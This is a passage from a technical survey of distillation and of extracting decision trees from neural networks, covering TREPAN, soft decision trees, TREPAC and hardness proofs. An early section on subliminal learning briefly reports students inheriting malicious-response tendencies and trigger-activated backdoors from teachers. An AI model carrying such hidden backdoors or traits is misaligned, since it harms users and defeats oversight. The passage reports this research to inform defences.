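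Researchers disagree about which training methods allow transfer. Nief and colleagues saw it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, and not when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and none with plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, although this needed much larger steps than the usual rule. The earlier failures may therefore be due to the settings of those experiments.

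The trait can also be easy to miss. Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with a standard system prompt, an instruction placed before every question. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

How the numbers convey a preference seems to vary between models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token (a word or piece of text) was with and without the trait. On average, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference when the trait was a preference for owls, and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious responses. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. The random numbers produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia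 but only 5–36% in OLMo.

Soft targets can pass on a teacher's preference more directly. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text, a filter removed passages that mentioned the animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for the next token at each position. The student acquired the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the comparison between teacher and student greatly reduced the transfer, and almost none remained from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the preference had therefore passed through the probabilities of animal names where the text did not mention the animal, much as Hinton's student learned to recognise a 3 from small probabilities.

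### Cheaper to run, no easier to read

Distillation can save a great deal of computation. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues replaced ten networks of about 85 million parameters each with one network of the same size. It classified 60.8% of short sound segments correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained without their outputs. But a network with 85 million parameters is still too large for a person to read, and even the MNIST student has about 1.3 million weights and biases, roughly half as many as its teacher.

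A good test score also does not show that the student has learned everything its users wanted and nothing else. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student has lost, such as calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) or the tendency to refuse harmful requests, because a retained score can hide such losses. Subliminal learning creates the opposite problem, in which the student gains a trait that the test does not measure. An arithmetic test, for example, would not reveal a new preference for owls. Inherited traits can be more serious than this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students acquired backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well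 as the one the teacher had.

For the student to be readable, it has to be something other than a neural network. Frosst and Hinton, for example, trained a soft decision tree on a network's outputs (see the next section). In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studies when a program that can inspect a network's weights as well as its outputs can turn the network into a simpler model. The section on decision trees as logical formulas covers this question.

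## Decision trees grown from queries

A decision tree classifies an input by a sequence of tests. Each outcome of a test leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label. A reader can follow any input down the tree and see which tests decided its label.

Standard learners such as CART and C4.5 grow a tree from the top. They choose the test that best separates the labels in the training set, divide the examples by its outcome, and repeat on each part. Each test therefore leaves fewer examples for choosing the tests below it. Extraction methods can avoid this shortage by querying the network on new inputs.

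### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN first relabels the training set with the network's answers. The tree begins as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf, replaces it with a test and adds a new leaf for each outcome.

To decide which leaf n to expand, it calculates

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf's label equals the network's answer. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network at that leaf. For example, a leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

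The 1995 version considers at least 1,000 inputs when choosing a test at each node. If only 30 training examples reach a node, the program generates 970 more inputs that satisfy every condition on the path from the root, and the network labels them. The program draws each feature's value independently. A later version by Craven re-estimates the features' distributions from the examples at a node if these distributions differ significantly from those higher up the tree, which captures some of the dependence between features. On six data sets, this change made almost no difference to fidelity.

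TREPAN makes a node a leaf when its queries show, at a chosen confidence level, that nearly all inputs reaching that node get the same answer. It keeps querying until one answer differs or until z²(1 − ε)/ε answers have all agreed, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the confidence level. For 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 answers, slightly fewer than the 60 from the earlier formula for a fixed model. The user also limits the number of tests in the whole tree, which gives some control over how readable it is.

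### Tests of the form "m of n"

A TREPAN test can combine several conditions in the form "m of n", which an input passes if at least m of the n listed conditions hold. TREPAN builds such a test by starting from the best single condition and adding others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one with each addition. It scores a test by its information gain, which is how much the test reduces the entropy of the answers. Entropy measures how mixed the answers are, from 0 bits when all are the same to 1 bit when half are yes and half are no.

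In the running example, all eight rows are equally likely. The network outputs yes for four rows and no for the other four, so the entropy at the root is 1 bit. The search goes as follows.

| Test | Network's answers if the input passes | Network's answers if it fails | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 yes, 1 no | 1 yes, 3 no | 0.19 |
| at least 1 of a, b | 4 yes, 2 no | 2 no | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of a, b | 2 yes | 2 yes, 4 no | 0.31 |
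| at least 2 of a, b, c | 4 yes | 4 no | 1 |

TREPAN can reach the last test from either two-condition test, by raising m in one case and leaving it unchanged in the other. All inputs on each side of the last test get the same answer, so TREPAN closes both leaves and returns a tree with one test. The equivalent tree with single-feature tests needs five. It checks a at the root, b on both branches, and c wherever a and b differ.

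The search can fail if it starts from the wrong condition. If the network outputs yes when at least two of the inputs are no, "a is yes" and "a is no" separate the outputs equally well, but only "a is no" leads to the right test. Craven therefore keeps the two best candidates at each step. A statistical test also rejects additions that barely change how the inputs divide, because a search over many conditions can otherwise fit chance patterns.

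Generating inputs below an m-of-n test is harder than below a single-feature test. TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring the more probable ones, and makes them true until m of them hold. It then draws the remaining features as usual. This distorts the sample. In the running example, TREPAN makes two of the three inputs yes and draws the third freely, so all three are yes in half of the generated inputs. The share should be a quarter, because that row is one of four equally likely rows that pass the test. TREPAN also forbids a feature from appearing in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Without this rule, finding an input that satisfies the whole path could become a hard logic problem.

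### What the first experiments found

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The extracted trees had at most 15 tests. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the data with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a learner that also uses m-of-n tests.

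| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

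The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly trained ones on all four tasks, and the differences were statistically significant on all but promoters. Comparison with ID2-of-3 helps separate the effect of the queries from that of the m-of-n tests. On heart disease, m-of-n tests alone raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.6%, while extraction from the network raised it to 81.8%.

Counting only tests makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one test can contain several conditions. Its heart-disease trees had 20.8 conditions on average, compared with 17.5 for C4.5, and its promoter trees had 23.8, compared with 11.2. In Craven's later experiments, which allowed up to 31 tests, the promoter trees averaged 11.7 tests with about nine conditions each, and fidelity was still only 89.1%. Craven explains that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of their 57 inputs,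 and that a small tree cannot express a sum of many small contributions well.

These comparisons do not show that extraction generally beats direct training. Craven chose the data sets for his thesis, including these four, because networks did better than tree learners on them. Even so, direct training did better on one of the two added tasks, predicting the stress in English words, where an improved version of ID2-of-3 reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the extracted trees. The ID2-of-3 trees averaged 137 tests, compared with 26 for TREPAN's, and Craven attributes the result largely to the size limit.

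Craven also ran TREPAN without generated inputs, using only the relabelled training set. Fidelity fell clearly on three of the six tasks, hardly changed on two, and rose from 89.3% to more than 95% on the telephone-fault task. He attributes the rise to the features in that task depending heavily on one another, as in the clinic example.

A disagreement can also matter less when the network only slightly favours one answer. Craven extracted a tree with five tests from a network that predicted whether the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark would rise or fall. The two agreed on only about 80% of days, yet simulated trading on their predictions produced similar profits. Craven suggests that the tree matched the large predicted changes and missed many of the small fluctuations around zero, where a rise and a fall are almost equally likely. The tree predicted the direction correctly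 on 60.6% of test days and the network on 61.6%, but with only 216 test days, neither was significantly better than always predicting a repeat of the previous day's move (52.8%).

### Fresh samples and single-feature tests

Many later methods kept TREPAN's queries but dropped its m-of-n tests, which Li and colleagues note make it harder to use on data with many features. Others extended TREPAN beyond classification. For example, *X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) applies it to networks that predict numbers.

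The method of Bastani and colleagues uses single-feature tests and draws new inputs for each node from the mixture of bell curves described earlier. It chooses tests by Gini impurity, which is r × 2p(1 − p) for a leaf with reach r where a share p of the answers are yes. The impurity is zero when all answers agree. For each leaf, the method finds the feature and threshold that reduce impurity most, then expands the leaf with the largest reduction.

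The running example shows why counting disagreements is not enough. After the test on a, the tree disagrees with the network on two of eight rows. Adding a test on b where a = yes does not change that number, because the rows with b = no are still split evenly between yes and no. A program that counted only disagreements would therefore have no reason to add it. But the test lowers the impurity of the a = yes branch from 0.1875 to 0.125, and a test on c then removes one of the two disagreements.

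Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, compared their 31-node trees with CART trees of the same size. Both methods learned from the original model's answers, but CART used only the training inputs, without new samples. For a neural network that identified the origin of wines, fidelity, measured by F1 score, was 0.913 with new samples and 0.905 without them. For a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on the same data, the scores were 0.938 and 0.890.

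The largest difference was on a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree had a fidelity of 86.8% and earned a reward of 190.0 when it controlled the cart, close to the original policy's 200. The CART tree had a fidelity of 83.8% but earned only 35.6. The section on control policies explains how a few wrong actions can reduce the reward this much.

Bastani and colleagues also used the trees to look for faults in models. They trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months and deliberately left in an invalid feature, the time until recurrence. They extracted ten trees of only seven nodes each, and the feature appeared in all ten and was the first test in six. In the wine task, some neural networks had F1 scores of at least 0.955 and the rest scored at most 0.741. Tests on the wine's chloride content appeared almost only in trees from the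 poor networks, so a developer could start looking for the fault there. In a separate study with 46 graduate students in machine learning, Bastani and colleagues found that their trees were at least as easy to interpret as rule lists or rule sets.

### Soft decision trees

Single-feature tests suit tables of meaningful columns better than images, where one pixel says little. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton let every test use the whole input. Each node has a filter w, with one weight per input, and a bias b. It sends an input x to the right with probability

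p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(w·x + b))),

where w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights and β sets how sharp the choice is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every label. To classify an input, the tree uses the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

For the running example, one node with β = 1 and the original unit's weights and bias is enough. The node is a copy of the unit, so understanding it means reading the same weights.

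The tree's size is fixed in advance, and gradient descent adjusts all filters and leaves together to match the soft targets. Early in training, some nodes tended to send almost every input down the same branch and then stopped learning. A penalty for using the two branches unevenly prevents this.

On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels was 94.45% accurate. Training it on a blend of the true labels and a network's predictions raised this to 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. On Connect4, where the task is to predict a game's outcome from a board position, using a network's predictions in training raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a set of letters described by numerical features, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the group of networks used as the teacher. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity. The bounds given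 earlier imply that the MNIST tree agreed with its network on between 95.97% and 97.55% of test images, and the letter tree with its teacher on between 76.9% and 85.1% of test cases.

Unlike an ordinary decision tree, the soft tree does not use tests that a person can state in words. One decision by the MNIST tree involves eight filters with 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights in total. Averaging the predictions of all leaves is slightly more accurate, but then the explanation includes all 255 filters. A reader can view a filter as a picture when the data are images or game boards, but for the letter data a filter is just a list of weights. One filter low in a smaller MNIST tree separates 3s from 8s by whether there is ink in the two places where a 3 would need closing to become an 8. The first filter of the Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in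 the centre.

Another drawback of training all nodes at once is that a change near the root alters which inputs every node below it receives. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) avoids this by growing a differentiable tree step by step, adding nodes only where they help. With enough nodes, these trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees with the same number of nodes.

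### Trees with a PAC guarantee

TREPAC, the method of Ozaki and colleagues, aims to guarantee that a decision tree is faithful to a neural network that gives one of two answers. The user chooses the maximum number of tests, s, and the number of sampled answers the tree may get wrong, k.

1. It draws m inputs from the query distribution and records the network's answers. It makes no further queries.
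2. It takes a node from a queue, beginning with the root, and gives it the single-feature test that leaves the lowest entropy.
3. It adds a new leaf to the queue if the leaf disagrees with more than k/(s + 1) of the sampled answers.
4. It stops when the queue is empty, when the tree has s tests, or when the tree disagrees with at most k answers in total.

A tree with s tests has s + 1 leaves, so if every leaf stays within its allowance, the total is at most k. Unlike TREPAN, TREPAC generates no extra inputs for particular branches, because they would not follow the distribution to which the guarantee applies. As a result, the lower nodes run short of data again.

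For a class H of permitted trees, Ozaki and colleagues give the sample size as

m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H|(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k.

This number of queries can be too small even for k = 0, because the proof replaces ε^j with ε for every number j of disagreements, which is invalid when j is 0. Suppose there are only two permitted models and ε = δ = 0.1. The formula gives 7 queries. A model that differs from the network on just over 10% of inputs would have about a 48% chance of matching all seven answers, but the guarantee allows at most 10%. The standard formula from the section on choosing queries gives 30 queries for the same case.

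In 2024, Ozaki and colleagues tried TREPAC on four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in a blank in a sentence. Each sentence gave a person's period of birth, place of birth and occupation, with the pronoun left blank. The oracle's answer was whichever of "she" or "he" the model scored higher. They built trees with 3, 6, 10 or 18 tests from samples of 124 to 546 sentences, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. All the trees had a training error below 20%, and those with 18 tests could match every sampled answer. Most of the tests concerned occupations. The most frequent rule, with a frequency of 0.50, was that a nurse is "she", followed by rules that an industrialist, a footballer or a boxer is "he". These findings agreed with an earlier study that had extracted rules from the same models.

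Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give only 360 different sentences, and six of the sixteen sample sizes are larger than that. Querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries than any of those six samples and given the exact fidelity. The experiment shows that the method runs on a language model and finds plausible rules, but a guarantee from sampling is useful only when there are too many inputs to check them all.

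TREPAC also assumes that some permitted tree matches the network on every input. Generalizing from a large enough sample to other inputs does not require this assumption, but without it there may be no tree with few enough disagreements. In the running example, the best tree with three tests is wrong on 12.5% of inputs, which would be acceptable for ε = 0.2. However, the formula adds about 14 inputs to the sample for each additional disagreement it permits, so the tree may disagree with the network on at most about 7% of the sample. TREPAC would almost always reach its size limit with too many disagreements and offer no guarantee, however many queries it made. Measuring the finished tree on a new sample would still give a reliable estimate of its fidelity.

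Allowing more tests may not help, because an exact tree can be enormous. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts networks into equivalent trees without queries. Networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units became trees of 39 to 398 nodes. A network that predicted forest types, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, became a tree of 7,638,684 nodes.

Approximate trees can also become too large for a person to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which copy control policies, have about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A reader can check any one decision in at most 15 or 20 tests, but cannot survey the whole policy. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) limited their tree to 100 leaves, and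 it chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest with 190,628 nodes did so in only 63.3%. They suggest that the training labels, three actions per state drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, are the reason. The small tree may have learned the most common action where the forest blended inconsistent ones.

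## Decision trees as logical formulas, and the cost of exact extraction

A decision tree with yes/no tests can be written as a logical formula. Each path from the root to a leaf labelled yes is a list of conditions, and the tree outputs yes exactly when an input meets all the conditions on one of those paths. This formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means it is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of conditions or their negations. Treating trees as formulas lets researchers prove how large a tree must be to reproduce a function exactly.

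### From paths to terms

For the running example, the five-test tree from the previous section tests c only where a and b differ. It has three leaves labelled yes (yes-leaves), so its DNF has three terms:

ab ∨ a¬bc ∨ ¬abc.

Here ab means "a and b", ∨ means "or", and ¬ negates the letter after it. The formula ab ∨ ac ∨ bc describes the same function with six conditions instead of eight. All three of its terms hold when a, b and c are all yes. Terms from a tree never overlap like this, because any two paths split at a test where an input can take only one branch.

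The share of yes answers is easier to calculate when the terms don't overlap. If all eight rows are equally likely, the tree's terms cover 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of them, which add up to the correct share, 1/2. The shorter formula's terms cover 1/4 each, and their sum of 3/4 is too high because all three terms cover the all-yes row.

The leaves labelled no (no-leaves) give a second DNF, ¬a¬b ∨ a¬b¬c ∨ ¬ab¬c, which is true exactly when the answer is no. A function with a small tree therefore has a short DNF for each answer. Many functions lack a short DNF for at least one answer, so they have no small tree.

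### Short formulas with enormous trees

The formula x₁y₁ ∨ x₂y₂ ∨ … ∨ xₖyₖ outputs yes if both features of at least one pair are yes. It has only k terms, but any exact decision tree for it needs at least 2^k leaves that output no.

To prove this, consider the 2^k inputs in which exactly one feature of each pair is yes. The correct answer for all of them is no. Suppose two of them reached the same leaf. They differ on some pair, where one input has x = yes and y = no and the other has the reverse. Since both followed the same path, that path tests neither x nor y. Setting both to yes in either input would then lead to the same leaf, although the correct answer would change to yes. Each of the 2^k inputs therefore needs its own no-leaf.

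For k = 20, the formula fits on one line, but the tree has at least 1,048,576 leaves labelled "no". The tree is large because it must repeat the tests for the remaining pairs after each way a pair can fail. Decision diagrams avoid this repetition by sharing subtrees.

A single network unit with equal weights can compute a majority vote of 15 yes/no features, but an exact decision tree for it needs at least 12,869 tests. The tree must answer yes to each of the 6,435 inputs with exactly eight yeses. The path for such an input must test all eight of its yes features, because changing an untested one to no would leave seven yeses and the tree would still answer yes. Two of these inputs therefore can't share a leaf, so the tree needs at least 6,435 yes-leaves. The same argument with yes and no exchanged gives at least 6,435 no-leaves, and a binary tree has one fewer test than it has leaves. The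 argument for yes-leaves also applies to the terms of a DNF, so any DNF for the vote needs at least 6,435 terms. TREPAN could express the vote with one test, "at least 8 of 15".

Both proofs concern exact trees, and an approximate tree can be much smaller. If all inputs are equally likely, the formula with 20 pairs outputs "no" on only 0.3% of them, so a single leaf that always answers "yes" has 99.7% fidelity. The majority vote is harder to approximate. A tree with five tests that takes the majority of three of the 15 inputs agrees with the full vote only 66% of the time.

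### ReLU networks as exact trees

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) claims that every neural network is already a decision tree, which seems to conflict with these sizes. The paper constructs the tree from the network's weights, without queries. The construction is easiest to follow for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

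1. The root tests whether the first hidden unit's sum is positive. The nodes below it test the second unit, and so on through the first layer.
2. Each branch now fixes which units are on and which are off. Replacing the "on" units by their sums and the "off" units by zero turns every sum in the second layer into a weighted sum of the original inputs. The branch continues with tests on those sums.
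3. After the last hidden layer, each leaf holds a linear function of the inputs, which gives the network's output.

For example, a ReLU network can compute the running example with two hidden units whose sums are a + b + c − 1 and a + b + c − 2. Its output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The tree has four leaves.

| a + b + c > 1? | a + b + c > 2? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
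| no | yes | (impossible) |
| yes | no | a + b + c − 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

In the third row, exactly two inputs are yes, so the output of 1 is correct. No input can reach the second row, and deleting it reduces the tree to three leaves.

A network with d hidden units gives a tree with 2^d leaves before any branches are deleted. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units produces at least 2^64 branches, and suggests removing those that are impossible or that no training example reaches. In one experiment, a network with four hidden units learned y = x², and deleting impossible branches reduced its tree from 16 leaves to 5. The tree showed that the network approximated the curve with five straight lines that met at x = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network had not learned that x² is symmetric around zero.

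That network had only one input. With two inputs, the 64 units of a layer correspond to 64 lines that divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 184 billion. The forest-type network in the previous section, for example, became a tree of more than seven million nodes.

Even a single path is hard to read, because each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, much as in a soft decision tree. Aytekin extends the claim to any activation function, but acknowledges that a smooth one, such as the logistic curve, gives each node infinitely many branches.

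*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence formally and notes that all the regions are hard to find and store. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) had shown that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves whose tests are weighted sums. The equivalence is therefore correct, but for most networks it replaces a compact description with one too large to read or even store.

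### Finding a small tree under uniform inputs

Even if a small tree matches the network exactly or nearly, an extraction method still has to find it. Theorists measure a tree's size by its number of leaves, s, which is one more than its number of tests. They study how the computing time grows with s, the number n of yes/no features, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted disagreement between the tree and the network.

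Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) gives a method for uniform inputs, where all 2^n inputs are equally likely. The number of random examples it needs grows only a little faster than s/ε, and the number of queries only a little faster than s, but its computing time grows like s/ε raised to a power proportional to log s.

*Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the fastest known algorithm for this setting. The algorithm relies on the influence of a feature, which is the probability that drawing a new random value for that feature changes the network's answer. In the running example, a new value for a changes the answer only if b and c differ and the new value differs from the old one, so the influence of a is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A program can estimate influences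 with queries alone.

A greedy method, similar to CART and C4.5, puts the most influential feature at the root and repeats this on each branch. But for some functions that a tree with s leaves can represent, the greedy tree needs roughly s^(log s) leaves before it does noticeably better than guessing.

Blanc and colleagues try several candidate features at each node instead of one. They prove that one can remove the less useful tests from any s-leaf tree until every remaining test has an influence of at least τ among the inputs that reach it, while adding at most τ log₂ s in extra disagreement. The influences of all features in an s-leaf tree add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ features can have an influence that large at any node. Setting τ = ε/log₂ s keeps the extra disagreement to at most ε and leaves at most (log₂ s)²/ε candidates per node. For s = 1,024 and ε = 0.05, that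 is at most 2,000 candidates, however many features the network has.

The total time is about n² × (s/ε)^(O(log((log s)/ε))), where O(…) means "at most proportional to". This is not polynomial, because the exponent grows with s, though only as the logarithm of the logarithm of s when ε stays fixed. The result concerns growth rates and does not provide a practical program, since 2,000 candidates at each of ten levels already allow about 10^33 sequences of tests. The network need not match any small tree exactly, because the algorithm returns a tree with at most s leaves whose disagreement with the network is at most ε more than that of the best such tree.

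*Open Problem* (2022) poses the question of whether a truly polynomial algorithm exists, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the 2021 bound. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) notes that polynomial time is enough if the extracted model need not be a tree. One known method returns the sign of a polynomial instead. So for uniform inputs, the known extra running time comes from requiring the output to be a tree.

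### Why other distributions are harder

Inputs are rarely uniform in practice, and the problem is NP-hard without that assumption. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that a fast algorithm for this problem would also yield a fast randomised algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

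Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, vertex cover. Given a graph, the task is to find a small set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Koch and colleagues define a function with one yes/no input per vertex. It outputs yes if exactly two inputs are yes and an edge joins the two corresponding vertices.

In an exact tree, the path taken by the all-no input must test at least one end of every edge. If it tested neither end of some edge, setting both ends to yes would lead to the same no-leaf, although the answer should be yes. The tested vertices therefore form a vertex cover, so a graph with no small vertex cover requires a large tree. The full proof enlarges the function until differences in cover size dominate the size of the tree, then constructs a distribution over a small set of inputs on which every small tree makes too many mistakes.

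The same function would be easy to approximate under uniform inputs. With 20 vertices, the output is yes for at most 190 of the 1,048,576 inputs, so a tree that always outputs no has a fidelity above 99.98%. The hard distribution puts much of its weight on inputs that a uniform sample would almost never include.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, show that finding a tree with at most C × s leaves is still NP-hard for any constant factor C. They first show that it is hard to come within a factor of 1 + δ of the smallest size, for some small δ. They then combine r copies of the function into one that outputs yes if an odd number of the copies do, which raises the factor to (1 + δ)^r. If δ were 0.01, 70 copies would raise the factor to about 2.

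| | Algorithm of 2021 | Hardness result of 2023 | Hardness result of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | uniform | any distribution | any distribution |
| Access to the network | queries | queries and random examples | queries and random examples |
| Does an s-leaf tree match the network? | not necessarily | yes | yes |
| Leaves allowed in the result | s | s | C × s |
| Permitted disagreement | any ε, above that of the best s-leaf tree | a fixed constant | a constant that depends on C |
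| Computing time | almost polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The assumption about the distribution separates the algorithm from the hardness results. The other differences make the task in the hardness results easier, but it remains NP-hard. More information about the network would not remove the difficulty, because the 2023 result holds even if the algorithm receives complete descriptions of the function and the distribution, and even if the function is described by a decision tree. Extracting a DNF instead does not help either. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) cites a proof by Feldman that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNFs from queries if it has to return a DNF.

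Product distributions, in which features are independent but each has its own probability of being yes, are an intermediate case. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the size of the greedy tree for these distributions in terms of the maximum and average depth of the best tree. The bound is loose, at about 10^43 leaves when the best tree is balanced with 32 leaves and ε is 0.05. Real features also tend to depend on one another, as in the clinic example.

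For arbitrary distributions, the best known method that runs faster than exponential time is Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's, published in 1989. Its running time and the size of its tree can both reach n^(O(log s)), so the tree may be far too large to read. But NP-hardness describes the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that general-purpose optimisation solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware, and now handle many NP-hard problems of useful size. The trees in trained networks may also be easier to find than those in the hardness proofs.

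### Using internal activations to find the tree

Boix-Adserà gives a condition under which they are. The setting is PAC-distillation, in which the algorithm receives random inputs and the network, including its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a model of the target form that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. In ordinary PAC learning, the algorithm sees only the random inputs and their labels.

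If the network's answer depends on only k of its features, queries alone can find them quickly. The search starts with two inputs that get different answers and, in one of them, changes half of the features on which they differ to match the other. The new input's answer must differ from one of the original two answers, so the search can continue with a pair that differs on half as many features. About seven queries single out one relevant feature among 100. After finding all k, the method fills in a table of 2^k answers. The table would be too large for a decision tree that uses many more features in total, even if each path tests only a few.

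For trees, Boix-Adserà assumes the linear representation property. This requires that, for every path that starts at the root, including those that stop before a leaf, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 if the input meets all the path's conditions and 0 otherwise. A number τ limits the size of the weights. The five-test tree has 11 such paths, one ending at each test or leaf.

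A network can compute a small tree without having this property. The single unit in the running example has the same activation when only a is yes as when only b is yes, so no multiple of that activation can show whether a is yes.

If the property holds, the activations can guide the search.

1. The program starts with the empty path and extends it by every possible condition. With 100 features, this gives 200 paths.
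2. For each path, it fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether an input meets the path's conditions. It discards the path if the probe's error is too large.
3. It extends each surviving path by one more condition and repeats the second step, up to a chosen depth.
4. It estimates how often the network answers yes on the inputs that meet each path's conditions, and assembles the best tree from these paths, starting with small subtrees and reusing them in larger ones.

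The list of paths stays manageable because the activations can represent only a limited number of them with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4) × τ² × M paths with k conditions can pass, where M is the average squared length of the activation vector. This limit does not depend on the number of features.

For uniform inputs, the total time is polynomial in the numbers of features, activations and leaves, in 1/ε, and in the sizes of the weights and activations. For other distributions, it also grows with 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. In a balanced tree, 2^r is about the number of leaves, but a tree with one very long path can have few leaves even though 2^r is very large. The trees in the hardness proof have long paths because one path has to test an entire vertex cover.

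To test whether trained networks have the property, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 features, five for each depth from 2 to 5, and trained a separate network on examples labelled by each tree. The practical version of the algorithm kept a fixed number of the best paths at each level. The table shows how often the extracted tree's output matched the original tree's.

| Depth | Paths kept per level | Agreement, five trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes |
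|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

With enough paths, the method recovered nearly every tree after checking a tiny share of the possibilities, so the activations contained usable traces of the paths. But these networks had learned from small trees, so there was always a small tree to find. The experiment does not show whether networks trained on real data have the property, and Boix-Adserà leaves that to later work.

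A separate theorem in the same paper shows that if the target form can match every network in question as closely as desired, a number of random inputs proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε is enough, as in the earlier formula for a single fixed model. The theorem doesn't provide a fast way to compute the match, and without a close match the number of inputs can be much higher.

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the approach to functions that have no small tree. One example is deciding whether a route of at most two edges connects the first and last vertices of a graph. Let xᵢ mean that an edge joins the first vertex to vertex i, and yᵢ that an edge joins vertex i to the last. If no edge joins the first and last vertices directly, the answer is x₁y₁ ∨ x₂y₂ ∨ …, with one term for each other vertex. By the earlier proof,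 an exact tree for a graph of 22 vertices needs more than a million leaves labelled "no".

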